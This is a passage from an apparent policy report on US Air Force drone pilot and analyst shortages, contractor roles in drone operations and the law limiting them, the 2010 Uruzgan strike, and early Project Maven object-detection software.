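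The Air Force needed instructors to train more pilots, but it had moved many of them into combat squadrons to keep the lines going. In April 2015 the chief of staff, General Welsh, said that the training units were staffed at 62 per cent and that half of their instructors were flying combat missions every day, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By those figures, less than a third of the planned teaching staff were teaching. The school was designed to produce 300 pilots a year but produced about 180, while about 240 left. The net loss was 60 pilots a year, enough to staff six lines.

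Departures made the work harder for those who stayed. Otto said pilots were leaving in growing numbers because they were working 12 hours a day, six days a week, according to Breaking Defense's *How To Cut Predator, Reaper UAV Crew In Half* (2015). Most of those who left must have come from crewed aircraft, because the separate career field for drone pilots dated only from 2010 and its members owed six years of service after training. GAO expected the first of them to become free to leave in about 2017.

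### Trained for one mission out of seven

Pilots need regular practice, which the military calls continuation training, to stay ready for missions they don't fly every day. In May 2015 GAO reported on the training records of seven squadrons at Creech, the base with the most Predator and Reaper units. Each pilot was supposed to practise seven kinds of mission. In fiscal 2014, on average, only 35 per cent of the pilots in these squadrons completed the training for all seven.

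At least 91 per cent of pilots completed the training for surveillance, but only 26 per cent did so for air interdiction, which means diverting or destroying an enemy's military potential. The rates differed because pilots could count combat flights as training if the flights met certain conditions, so they easily met the requirements for the missions they flew every day. They spent less than 2 per cent of their flying hours on practice.

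The seven squadrons were not a random sample, and GAO warned against generalising from them or from a single year. The officer in charge of three of them had excused their pilots from training for four of the missions because of the shortage, which probably accounts for part of the low figure. But the problem extended beyond Creech. General Carlisle, who had succeeded Hostage at Air Combat Command, wrote in December 2014 that drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007. Pilots in all seven of GAO's Air Force focus groups said their units could not train because they had too few people.

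Each pilot still controlled one aircraft, with a sensor operator in the next seat, but might have had little recent practice at attacking targets.

### From 65 lines to 60

Carlisle warned in a leaked memo of a "perfect storm" of rising demand and falling recruitment. Stars and Stripes reported that he wanted the Air Force to ask the Pentagon to require fewer than 65 lines. Defense Secretary Ash Carter agreed in 2015 to cut the number, first to 61 and then to 60.

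Cutting five lines freed 50 pilots at the official ratio, and 35 to 42 at the ratios squadrons were actually flying. The main Reaper school, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, later had 147 posts for pilot instructors, so the freed pilots could have filled between a quarter and a third of them. Lieutenant General Darryl Roberson, who ran Air Force training, called the cut a "big deal" because it let combat pilots become instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

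The military as a whole did not plan to watch fewer places. Under what Otto called the "Get Well Plan", the Army would fly 16 lines with its own version of the Predator and contractors would fly ten, which with the Air Force's 60 made a total of 86. At its own staffing ratio, the Air Force would have needed 260 more pilots to fly those 26 lines. Otto told the Defense Writers Group that this was much better than ordering the Air Force to fly all 86.

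### Pay, reservists and borrowed pilots

In January 2015 the Air Force raised drone pilots' monthly incentive pay from $650 to $1,500, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Training Drone Pilots*. It later added retention bonuses of up to $25,000 a year, and then $35,000.

The Air Force paid the larger bonus to keep experienced pilots, particularly those who could become instructors. Two years of the bonus cost $70,000, slightly more than the $65,000 the Air Force spent on a drone pilot's basic training. But the $65,000 did not include the months a pilot then spent learning to fly the Reaper, and a new graduate could not teach.

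GAO found that in fiscal 2019, 75 per cent of eligible pilots who had flown crewed aircraft accepted the bonus, compared with 53 per cent of specialist drone pilots, who had only ever flown drones. These acceptance rates understate how many pilots stayed, since some turned down the money to keep their freedom to leave. Specialists made up 18 per cent of all drone pilots in December 2013 and 64 per cent six years later.

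Sensor operators began receiving extra pay in November 2017 and bonuses in October 2018. The share who re-enlisted after their first enlistment rose from 42 per cent in fiscal 2017 to 64 per cent in the first part of fiscal 2019. The timing suggests the money helped, but senior sensor operators told GAO the payments were too small to affect their decisions, and contractors were offering some of them more than $100,000 a year.

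The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Air Force also called on the National Guard and Reserve and planned to seek volunteers. A later plan moved some of the work to Air National Guard units permanently. The service also kept borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft. Even counting those pilots, it was still more than 200 short in March 2016, according to AIN (2016). Borrowing filled seats quickly but only temporarily, and it left the crewed squadrons without those pilots.

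### A bigger school

The most important remedy was to train more people. Roberson planned to double the number of pilots trained each year from 192 to 384. AIN gives similar totals, 180 in fiscal 2015 and 334 in 2016, but says they include both pilots and sensor operators, so the increase in pilots may have been smaller than Roberson planned.

Otto thought a lack of instructors was the real constraint. The Air Force tried to fill every instructor post at the school and briefly came close. The table combines GAO figures for the whole active-duty attack drone force with figures for Holloman.

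| Group | Date | Funded posts | People in post | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pilots | August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 78% |
| All pilots | September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 80% |
| All sensor operators | September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 72% |
| Pilot instructors | March 2017 | 147 | 137 | 93% |
| Pilot instructors | September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 75% |
| Sensor operator instructors | November 2016 | 141 | 128 | 91% |
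| Sensor operator instructors | September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 58% |

The school lost most of its gains within three years, and it had too few instructor posts to begin with. The Air Force had based the number of posts on a 2009 course of 49 training days, but by 2019 the course lasted 83. Even with every post filled, active-duty instructors could have taught only 47 per cent of it. In July 2019 they were teaching 27 per cent and contractors 53 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent went untaught. In June, the commander responsible had ordered changes that suspended about 15 per cent of the syllabus.

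Many of the new instructors were also inexperienced. Of 25 due to arrive for the 2019–20 training year, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in an operational squadron. They needed more training before they could teach some of the classes, but they counted as filling a post while they were learning.

### Enlisted pilots for an unarmed aircraft

The Army already used enlisted operators, and in 2014 GAO criticised the Air Force for never studying whether it could do the same. Air Force officials said they preferred officers because the aircraft fly in complex airspace and sometimes fire missiles.

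Losey (2015) reported in *Enlisted pilots?* that senior enlisted leaders disagreed about using enlisted pilots at a conference that September. Chief Master Sergeant Matthew Caruso of Air Force Special Operations Command said the Air Force had not yet considered what it would mean to give enlisted airmen authority to release weapons, which had legal implications for the whole country. Chief Master Sergeant Victoria Gamble of Air Mobility Command replied that it had used enlisted pilots in earlier shortages and needed them again.

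In December 2015 the Air Force compromised by letting enlisted airmen train to fly the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, under the supervision of officers. Welsh said it was too soon to discuss other aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. By March 2018, 11 enlisted pilots were flying missions, 30 more were in training and the service had selected another 30.

The programme did very little to ease the shortage in Predator and Reaper squadrons. At most it let some officers move from the Global Hawk to the Reaper, and 11 pilots would barely have filled one line. Otto had already said he did not consider enlisted pilots the solution, arguing that the Air Force could find officers to fly drones but not enough people to teach them.

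### Otto's single-seat cockpit

In October 2015 Otto suggested redesigning the control station so that one person could both fly a Reaper and work its cameras. He said F-16 pilots did both jobs alone over Afghanistan, at night and wearing night-vision goggles, while the Reaper took two people on the ground at Creech. "Why haven't we thought about architecting that into a one-person job?" he asked. The new station would still allow a second person for harder missions.

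FlightGlobal reported that the 60 lines needed about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators, and that the change could reduce the number of sensor operators by hundreds. Breaking Defense put the possible reduction at 1,000 posts, which would mean almost never using the second seat. A reporter who had covered Otto's remarks told The World (2015) that the aim was to save money.

The comparison with the F-16 has weaknesses. A fighter pilot usually flies for a few hours and does not have to watch a house all night. A drone pilot also handles a constant stream of chat and radio messages, and McGrogan and Schneider had already used a model to show how much those add to the workload.

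The proposal would also have reduced the need for sensor operators, when the Air Force in 2015 was short of pilots. A single-seat station still needs a pilot at every hour of the day, and that pilot has to learn both jobs. During fiscal 2016 the service had more than 90 per cent of the sensor operators it had funded. Otto expected a "significant" effect on the pilot shortage, but it is hard to see how the proposal would have had one unless sensor operators retrained as pilots. It would have suited 2019 better, when 28 per cent of sensor operator posts were empty.

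Otto's single-seat design would have kept one vehicle per operator, but it could have changed supervision more than multi-aircraft control did. When one pilot flew four Predators, each aircraft still had a sensor operator whose only job was to watch. In a single-seat station, the person watching the target would also have been flying the aircraft, answering the radio and deciding whether to fire.

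The Air Force kept its two-person crews, and in 2020 GAO still described a Reaper crew as a pilot and a sensor operator. The 2023 flying manual lets a pilot work alone in quiet phases, but someone must still fill the second seat for an attack. This is close to part of what Otto wanted. His other suggestion, automatic landing, reached the squadrons about ten years later.

Money was probably a factor. At the start of October 2015 Otto had told the Defense Writers Group that the Air Force had too much capacity for low-end wars and needed to invest in fighters, tankers and a new bomber. New Reaper cockpits would have had to compete with all of these for funding.

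### A promise of rest

Air Combat Command asked its drone crews and their families why people were leaving. It received nearly 2,500 comments and used them to develop more than 140 initiatives. One was to open new bases, because many crews disliked having to live in remote places. Reaper operations began at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina in fiscal 2018, giving crews another choice of assignment.

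Other initiatives made less progress than the Air Force claimed. In 2019 it reported "an almost 90 percent solution" and closed the office that had been tracking the initiatives. GAO found that "complete" could mean only that the office had passed a task to somebody else. The list of completed items included a new Reaper wing that did not yet exist.

The Air Force also set a minimum of ten pilots per line on 30 November 2015, according to GAO's *Air Force*, an online record of what happened to the 2014 recommendations. Squadrons had been flying with seven or eight, so the new minimum was an improvement if the Air Force kept to it, although officials had earlier said that ten was too few even as a normal level. A new manpower standard in 2017 also counted the support staff that a squadron needs.

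The most ambitious change was the rest-cycle policy of January 2017, which the Air Force calls "combat-to-dwell". Soldiers who deploy overseas eventually come home for a period of training and leave. Drone crews fought from home, so they never got that break. Under the new policy, a squadron would either fly combat missions or rest and train at any given time. The Air Force planned to put the policy fully into effect in fiscal 2024.

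If four squadrons fly a fixed number of lines, the service needs a fifth, and so 25 per cent more crews, to let one squadron rest at any given time without cutting lines. The need for extra crews to allow rest was one reason the official requirement for drone pilots rose by about 74 per cent between fiscal 2015 and 2019.

GAO's 2020 review found that the Air Force's attack squadrons had gained 412 pilots in four years, an increase of 45 per cent, yet a fifth of their pilot posts were still empty. The 1,320 pilots they had in September 2019 would have filled all 1,168 posts funded in 2015. But the Air Force had since funded another 484 posts under new standards that included time to rest and train, so the shortage was about as bad as before.

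GAO also found that the Air Force had no overall measure of whether it would have enough people by 2024. Air Combat Command assumed it would have to replace about 30 per cent of its pilots every year. At the 2019 strength, that is 396 pilots, slightly more than the school's planned output of 384. The assumption was probably too high, since the force had been growing by about 100 pilots a year, but it left no margin if the school trained fewer pilots than planned.

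### Why pilots did not get more aircraft

The Air Force responded to the shortage by flying fewer lines, paying people to stay, training more people and setting a minimum crew ratio. It did not revive the plan to have one pilot fly several Predators or Reapers. This counts against the simple theory that a service short of people will give each operator more vehicles.

It is weaker evidence that the Air Force objected to the idea. Carter could cut five lines simply by deciding to, whereas new control stations would have taken years to buy and test. The old multi-aircraft system also suited these wars badly, because strikes had become common and it let a pilot attack with only one aircraft at a time.

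The Air Force could also hand 26 lines to the Army and contractors, and some of the rest to the National Guard. A service without such help, or without the money for bonuses and a larger school, might have chosen differently. American commanders were also fighting enemies who could rarely shoot a drone down, so when a line was not flown, they had less video but seldom lost a battle as a result.

The shortage also weakened human supervision, because crews were tired and missed training, and their school was understaffed. The number of vehicles per operator does not reflect any of these problems, and a rule requiring one pilot for every aircraft would not have prevented them.

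### More crews than aircraft

By May 2024, Air Force officials had told GAO that they no longer had a shortage of drone crews because so many were staying. They said they also had enough instructors because the number of crews who needed training had changed, so they had not acted on a 2021 study of how many instructors the school needed. GAO was still monitoring the rest-cycle policy, which was due to take full effect that year.

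The Air Force's Reaper fleet then shrank quickly. It had 231 aircraft in an earlier year and 165 at the start of fiscal 2026, in October 2025, according to budget documents cited by TWZ (2026). General Atomics stopped making the model in 2025 after Air Force orders dwindled. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and by May the fleet was down to 135.

Counts of the losses differ. The Congressional Research Service listed 28 Reapers lost in the Iran war, according to The Washington Times (2026), which adds that Yemen's Houthis had shot down another 17 drones over nine years. TechRadar's *45 MQ-9 Reaper drones have been destroyed in the Iran war* cites a *Washington Post* figure of about 45 for the Iran war alone. That figure may combine the two conflicts, since 28 and 17 make 45, but losses could also have risen over the summer. The lower figure is consistent with the decrease of 30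 aircraft between October and May.

A line takes about four aircraft, three near the area of operations and one at home for training. At that rate, 231 Reapers could support 57 lines, 165 could support 41, and 135 could support 33. Thirty-three lines need 330 pilots at the minimum crew ratio. The Air Force had four times that many in 2019. Some had instructor or staff jobs, and the total has surely changed since, but aircraft now look scarcer than pilots.

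Hostage's warning about air defences had proved largely right, although "useless" was too strong, since crews used Reapers to find Iranian missile launchers. The Air Force has been buying back whatever Reapers it can find and plans to strip some of its own for parts. Lieutenant General Chris Niemi, who is in charge of modernising the force, said in September that the losses would take years to replace (Janes, 2026).

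With so few Reapers, the Air Force has little reason to make each pilot fly more of them. That could change with the next aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed surveillance drones that can swarm their targets. If the Air Force bought many of these drones and still needed ten pilots for each one in the air, it would soon be short of pilots again.

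## Contractors as drone operators and intelligence analysts

The Air Force planned to hand ten combat lines to companies in 2015, adding to work that contractors had done since the Predator's first sorties. General Atomics supplied some of the pilots for those sorties, according to the defence writer Richard Whittle, whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites.

Contractors appealed to the services mainly because they don't count toward end strength, so a service that has reached its limit can still hire them. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) gave this as a reason to keep contract maintenance. At the time, contractors did 75 per cent of the flight-line maintenance on Air Combat Command's Predators and Reapers, and all of it for Air Force Special Operations Command. If the 75 per cent applied to the 55 airfield maintainers in the 2015 breakdown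 of a combat line, companies would have supplied about 41 people per line, more than its pilots and sensor operators combined.

Contractors were not obviously cheaper than airmen or government civilians. Air Combat Command and the headquarters logistics staff both wanted to replace every flight-line contractor with an airman, and the planners described military maintenance as "potentially less expensive". *Who Flies the Pentagon's Drones?*, by the federal employees' union AFGE, makes a similar argument for government civilians and adds that Pentagon officials had told Congress civilians were more cost-effective than contractors. The union suspected that a cap on civilian staff had pushed the Air Force towards contractors, and such a cap can lead a service to hire more expensive workers. AFGE had its members' jobs to protect, but the planners' remark about maintenance also suggests that contractors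 may cost more.

### Maintaining and launching the aircraft

Maintenance is the largest and least disputed of the contractors' jobs. General Atomics received more than $700 million over two years for repairs, software, logistics and flight support on most of the Air Force's drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force hires civilian drone pilots for combat patrols; critics question legality* (2015). Some of this work involves weapons. Amentum, a maintenance company, describes in *RPA O&M* how it stores and assembles munitions and delivers them to the flight line, so a contractor may handle a missile that an airman later fires.

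Launch and recovery is harder to separate from other services. In April 2015 the Air Force approved a one-year lease of a Reaper and a ground control station from General Atomics, along with a crew to fly and maintain the aircraft, presumably including people to launch and land it. Launching is the flying job furthest from a strike, because the local crew hands over control before the aircraft begins surveillance.

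### Flying unarmed surveillance lines

General Atomics began flying surveillance missions for the Pentagon in August 2015, according to Defense One's *Predator Drone Maker General Atomics Flying Spy Missions For the Pentagon* (2015). Boeing's pilots already flew its ScanEagle, a small, unarmed drone, for the military, but flying the Reaper was a much bigger step for contractors. Also in August, the Air Force approved a contract with a second company, Aviation Unmanned of Addison, Texas, to provide pilots and sensor operators for government-owned Reapers. A former Reaper pilot had founded the company three years earlier.

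By November the two companies were flying two lines. The Air Force planned to raise this to ten by 2019, as part of an increase from 60 lines to 90. General Carlisle said the contractors flew only surveillance missions and could not fire missiles or mark targets with a laser. He told the Los Angeles Times that contractors "are not combatants".

The companies could not produce experienced pilots any faster than the Air Force could. Officials who approved the Aviation Unmanned contract wrote that a lack of cleared and currently qualified Reaper pilots was "a major concern". At the official crew ratio, ten lines would require 100 pilots. General Atomics planned to open a school by March 2016, but expected to have only 16 to 30 students at a time. At first, most of the pilots must have come from the Air Force. The contracts helped if they brought back pilots who had already left, but if better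 pay persuaded serving pilots to leave, the contracts moved the shortage from one employer to another and probably raised the cost of each pilot.

Senator Claire McCaskill asked the Air Force to explain why it was still using contractors as operators, according to Law360's *McCaskill Says Air Force Drone Contracting Isn't A Good Fix*. The practice spread to the Marine Corps anyway. The War Zone's *US Navy Wants to Hire Contractors to Fly Their Own MQ-9 Reaper* describes a 2018 plan for General Atomics to fly unarmed Reapers for US Marines in Afghanistan. *Marines Transition to Government-Owned Reaper UAS* (Leishman, 2021) reports that by September 2021 the Marine Corps had moved to Reapers that the government owned and contractors operated.

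### Watching the video

Contract analysts received much less attention until July 2015, when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism identified ten companies that had supplied people to analyse military surveillance video in the previous five years. Its reporters used procurement records, contracts obtained under freedom of information law, online CVs and interviews with a dozen insiders. They could not cover the CIA, whose contracts are secret. The table lists the contracts they found the most detail about.

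| Company | Customer | Start | Value | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIC | Air Force Special Operations Command | 2007 | $49 million | 202 |
| L-3 Communications | Special Operations Command | 2010 | $155 million over five years | – |
| MacAulay-Brown | Air Force Special Operations Command | 2011 | $60 million over three years | 187 |
| TransVoyant | Marine Corps exploitation team in Afghanistan | 2012 | Up to $49 million | – |
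| Zel Technologies | Air Force Special Operations Command | 2015 | $12 million in the first year | More than 100 |

The value for SAIC comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) and probably refers to the same contract. The figure for Zel counts only imagery analysts, but the company also had to provide experts on regions such as Somalia and Syria.

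MacAulay-Brown charged about $107,000 a year for each analyst. CBO puts the cost of an enlisted member at $110,400 in 2023, but that was after more than a decade of inflation, so the contractor was probably somewhat more expensive, at least if veterans' benefits are left out. However, the Air Force did not have to train the analysts and could end the contract when demand fell.

Outsourcing also let budget officers cut spending on analysts, and with it their number and quality, without reducing end strength. Mary Blackwell, who ran one of the subcontractors at Hurlburt Field, told the Bureau that analysts' pay had fallen by 15 to 20 per cent since budget caps took effect in 2013. Military pay was set, she said, and "the only place where there's any room is the contracts". One contractor complained that the cuts were driving good analysts away.

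Contractors and government civilians together made up about one in ten of the people working in intelligence exploitation, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015). An analyst at Hurlburt Field, whom the Bureau calls John, estimated the proportion there at one in eight. Just Security, a legal website, later cited his estimate for that base as the share among all such analysts.

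Either proportion is small and would mean three or four contractors among the 30 video analysts on a combat line. But the proportion does not measure their influence. Contractors were nearly always former military analysts, and they stayed while airmen moved on to other posts. One contractor told the Bureau that officers treated experienced contractors as a "right-hand man".

### What the law reserves for the government

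Two bodies of law limit what contractors may do. American procurement law determines which jobs the government can give to a company, and the law of war determines the legal position of a civilian who takes part in fighting.

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform it. The definition covers using discretion to make decisions on the government's behalf, but does not normally cover gathering information for officials or advising them.

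In a 2011 policy letter, the White House's procurement office listed combat and the command of military forces among the functions that contractors may not perform. The Pentagon's Instruction 1100.22, as amended in December 2017, reserves a job for the government if its mission includes the planned use of destructive force (Department of Defense, 2017). Contractors may still provide technical support if someone else makes the discretionary decisions.

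A contract analyst may type "possible rifle" into the chat channel because an officer can weigh that information and reject it. The decision to clear an aircraft to fire commits the United States to killing someone, so the analyst may not make it.

Under the policy letter, advice also becomes an inherently governmental function if the contractor's work comes so close to the final decision that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgment. Nobody can tell from a job description whether this has happened, because it depends on what the officer does with the advice. Franklin (2016) notes in *Private Intelligence Contracting in Syria* that lawyers have long disagreed about whether contracted intelligence analysis breaches the 1998 Act.

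Under the law of war, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so. They also lack the immunity that protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Lawfare's *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?* explains that calling the work "support" makes no difference. The Pentagon maintains in its law of war manual that authorised contractors would still be entitled to prisoner-of-war status. An analyst in Florida is unlikely to be captured, so procurement law is the more practical limit on this work.

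Some Air Force lawyers wanted stricter limits on contractors. Lieutenant Colonel Duane Thompson, chief lawyer of the Operations Law Division, wrote in 2008 that anyone who relays target identification for an imminent attack to those carrying it out should be in uniform. He found civilian involvement in intelligence collection, analysis and planning "less objectionable" because it was further from combat. Major Keric Clanahan argued in the *Air Force Law Review* in 2013 that the case for barring contractors from a task grew stronger the closer the task was to the "kill chain", the six steps from finding a target to assessing a strike. He wanted only military personnel to serve as pilots and sensor operators.

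The Air Force's limits on contractor-flown Reapers were looser than either proposal. Contractors could find people, fix their location and track them, but had to stop before marking or attacking a target. Another aircraft could use what they had found.

### The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

These distinctions can be tested in unusual detail against one mission, which *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) reconstructs from the records of a military inquiry. In the early hours of 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan police and soldiers landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. An AC-130 gunship crew spotted vehicles driving towards the village, and a Predator crew in Nevada soon took over watching them.

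The three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark for safety. At 8.46 a.m. two American helicopters destroyed the vehicles. The inquiry counted 15 or 16 dead, and elders from the victims' villages named 23.

#### Who reported what

The exploitation team at Hurlburt Field included six enlisted analysts. A civilian employee of SAIC oversaw them as "primary screener" and summarized what they saw in written reports, which she sent to the Predator pilot by chat. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, was surprised to learn that she was not in the military. "What company do you work for?" he asked her, according to the transcript the Los Angeles Times obtained.

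*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, gives the times of the messages. At 5.34 the screeners reported a possible weapon on a man in the back of a truck, and the pilot quickly passed this on as a possible rifle. At 5.36 they reported at least one child. The sensor operator swore and asked where, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to identify children than rifles. Two minutes later the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller with the ground troops that there were two "possible children".

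At 5.41 the pilot told the controller that the crew had seen the "potential use of human shields". He had not checked this with the screeners, who had just reported a man helping a child into a vehicle.

The screeners later changed "children" to "adolescents". Holder attributes the change to a long negotiation between the analysts, the crew and the controller, who said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". The SAIC employee told McHale she had made the change after deciding that the children looked between 7 and 13 years old, though a 7-year-old is not an adolescent.

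The screeners also wrongly supported the crew's identification of three rifles. Nobody found any weapons after the strike. The SAIC employee had called them "possible weapons" and said nobody could tell from the video what the men were holding. She also reported that the vehicles had turned off the road and were no longer approaching the American troops. When the helicopters attacked, the vehicles were 21 kilometres from Khod.

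#### Who decided

The decision to strike was up to the Army captain commanding the ground force, who believed the convoy was trying to outflank his position. He had no direct contact with the SAIC employee, whose reports went to the pilot in Nevada, then to the controller and finally to him. She learned of the strike only afterwards, and told McHale it was not her job to second-guess military commanders.

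McHale put most of the blame on military personnel. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the Predator crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan failed to give the captain evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

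Staffing was part of the problem at one of those command posts. The officer on duty that night had little training and had been in the job for three weeks, and his senior officers were asleep. Nobody contacted the military lawyers at the two special operations headquarters. The exploitation team in Florida, by contrast, had doubled up every position because there was so much to watch, but the extra analysts couldn't correct what the pilot told the ground troops by radio.

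The US Army Special Operations Command suggested that a contractor might avoid a definite judgment for fear of legal liability or losing the contract. McHale replied that in this case he had found "no action or inaction by screeners that negatively influenced the engagement". That finding seems too generous, since the screeners' report of a possible weapon strengthened the crew's suspicions early on. But Clanahan overstated a contractor's influence when he wrote that the decision to strike was "largely based" on her analysis. The crew accepted her analysis where it suggested a threat and disputed the rest.

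McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against the intention of McChrystal's 2009 order to reduce civilian deaths. Under the procurement rules, the contractor had advised the officer who made the decision. She had not pre-empted his judgment, because her messages reached him through the pilot, who changed their emphasis. Thompson's stricter rule would have excluded her, because she sent information about a possible target directly to the pilot of an armed aircraft.

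Replacing the contractor with an airman would probably have changed little, because the warning about children reached the pilot more than three hours before the strike and uniformed personnel discounted it. Uruzgan shows that a military decision-maker is a weak safeguard when others have already filtered what that person hears. It is only one case, and Holder cautions that nothing comparable is public, so it can't show how often this happens.

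### Where the argument over contractors stands

Critics argue that an analyst's words can determine whether a strike happens before an officer formally decides. John's inside account to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism partly supports this. He said that people reading the chat would interpret anything he wrote "in the most hostile way" and that an observation was hard to take back. He compared himself to a citizen who tells the police that somebody is dangerous. The caller has no power to arrest anyone, but the police arrive ready for a threat.

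Contractors could have even more influence in stopping a strike. Another analyst told the Bureau that video analysts could, in some circumstances, tell the crew to abort. But John said analysts saw the video slightly later than the crew, and the military might "cut the screener out entirely" when events moved fast. That would keep a contractor away from the final decision, but it would also remove one of the people able to spot a mistake.

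Other critics objected to contractors flying the aircraft at all. William Hartung, of the Center for International Policy, told the Los Angeles Times that the best way to avoid a slippery slope was to ban contractors from flying any drone mission. The ethicist Patrick Lin told Defense One that hiring them for surveillance could lead to outsourcing strikes. Chris Pehrson of General Atomics did not expect strikes to be outsourced and had personal reservations about the idea, because a government authority was always part of the targeting chain.

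Deptula said contractors were in no danger of becoming combatants, since less than 2 per cent of drone missions involved weapons. That figure matches the years before 2010, but strikes later became much more common. Contractor-flown Reapers never fire, so the relevant number would be how often their video leads another crew to fire.

The better defence of contractors is their experience. The youngest were usually in their mid-to-late twenties, while many of the airmen had come straight from high school and changed posts at about the time they became competent. A military crew with a good contractor may identify an object such as a broom more reliably than a crew with a new airman. Continuity could also survive a change of company. When Zel took over from MacAulay-Brown, MacAulay-Brown continued to provide some of the specialists as a subcontractor.

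That continuity weakens another argument for contractors, which is that the government can replace a company that performs badly. Jerome Traughber, a former Air Force programme manager, told the Bureau that the government replaced such companies quickly. But he also said the officials overseeing contracts had more work than they could handle during the surge in Afghanistan. Daniel Gordon, who once ran federal procurement policy, said officials avoided giving bad ratings because a company might sue.

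Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, opposed letting contractors fly armed drones but was comfortable with "some contractors sprinkled in" among the analysts, because many people usually watch the same target. He would not want a contractor telling a commander where the target was unless the commander could confirm it personally. He thought commanders preferred people in uniform mainly because the military justice system gave commanders more authority over them.

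Blanchard's test is more useful than a count of military staff because it depends on whether anyone else has time to check the contractors' work. Laura Dickinson, a specialist in military contracting at George Washington University, told the Bureau that the ban on contractors making targeting decisions could become meaningless if their share of the workforce grew too large. The same could happen without any new contractors if fewer airmen were checking their work.

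The Air Force answered that its own personnel supervised contractors in real time. A spokesman said in 2011 that someone in uniform must review any contractor analysis that contributes to targeting. MacAulay-Brown's contract that year also barred its employees from commanding or supervising military personnel. A year earlier, at the time of the Uruzgan strike, the SAIC employee was overseeing six military personnel.

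### Contracts in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force signed another large maintenance contract sixteen years after headquarters staff said they wanted airmen to do all the flight-line maintenance. In November 2025, Amentum won Reaper work worth up to $995 million over five years, according to Oxford (2025) in *Amentum secures up to 995M dollar US Air Force contract*. Army Recognition's *Pentagon awards $995M Air Force contract to Amentum for MQ-9 Reaper maintenance* reports that Amentum's teams will work overseas and at bases including Creech.

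Companies also continue to fly drones under long contracts. General Atomics owns and operates six Reapers for US Africa Command, according to Shephard Media's *MQ-9As to continue AFRICOM support under new task order*. It is a subcontractor to SMX, whose agreement is worth up to $2.3 billion, has options until 2029, and also covers intelligence analysis. When the Air Force defended contractor-flown missions in 2015, it said its usual military intelligence units would handle the information. Under the Africa agreement, one group of companies can both fly the aircraft and interpret the footage.

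The legal test has changed less than the contracts have. In February 2026, federal rules on private security companies still directed commanders to Instruction 1100.22, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the code.

The same test would apply if a company supervised an autonomous weapon, though none of these contracts is for one. Contractors already fly unarmed Reapers, so they could probably also supervise a group of unarmed aircraft that flew themselves. Authorising an attack would remain a government job. An employee who told an armed aircraft which area to search and which kinds of target to attack would be harder to classify, because the aircraft might fire at a target that no officer had looked at.

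A company that sells hours of surveillance at a fixed price also has a reason to give each operator more aircraft, since it keeps whatever it saves on staff. The rules on inherently governmental functions do not limit how many aircraft each operator controls, so the government would have to write a limit into the contract.

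## Replacing analysts with software, 2017 to 2026

The U.S. Air Force's 2009 flight plan allotted more than three times as many posts to exploitation as to pilots, so cutting a third of the exploitation posts would have reduced staffing more than removing every pilot. Analysts were also scarce, partly because linguists take a long time to train, and Air Force planners wanted research laboratories to automate the "labor intensive functions" of the analysts' work.

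Hiring alone could not have closed the gap. Filling one seat around the clock takes about four people, so a wide-area camera filming ten places would need 40 analysts just to keep one viewer on each picture, compared with the 30 video analysts on an ordinary combat line. Satellites produce even more material. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its imagery. If those are working years, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does.

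This is not a realistic staffing target, because nobody needs to inspect every image that closely. But during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Software that searches such video does work that analysts weren't doing, so it doesn't take their jobs.

### From watching to confirming

In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to bring artificial intelligence into military operations. The effort became Project Maven. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

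In Maven's early work on object detection, developers trained software on large amounts of drone footage until it could pick out people, vehicles and buildings. On an analyst's screen, the software now draws a yellow box around each object it finds and adds a label, which the analyst accepts or rejects. Analysts can work through boxes from several videos instead of watching one video for a whole shift, and counting vehicles or people now takes little of their time.

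In this new task, analysts can catch the software's false detections more easily than the objects it misses. Suppose 100 vehicles pass a drone's camera, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 20 things that are not vehicles. An analyst who checks all 100 boxes can reject the 20 mistakes, but has no prompt to look for the 20 missing vehicles. Similarly, if the software fails to mark a person standing beside a target, an analyst who looks only at the boxes may never see that person.

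Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software was about 80 per cent accurate a week into its first combat trials. That figure does not separate missed objects from false alarms, and the software has surely improved since. Soldiers who used a later version noticed that its accuracy fell when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to correct the problem.

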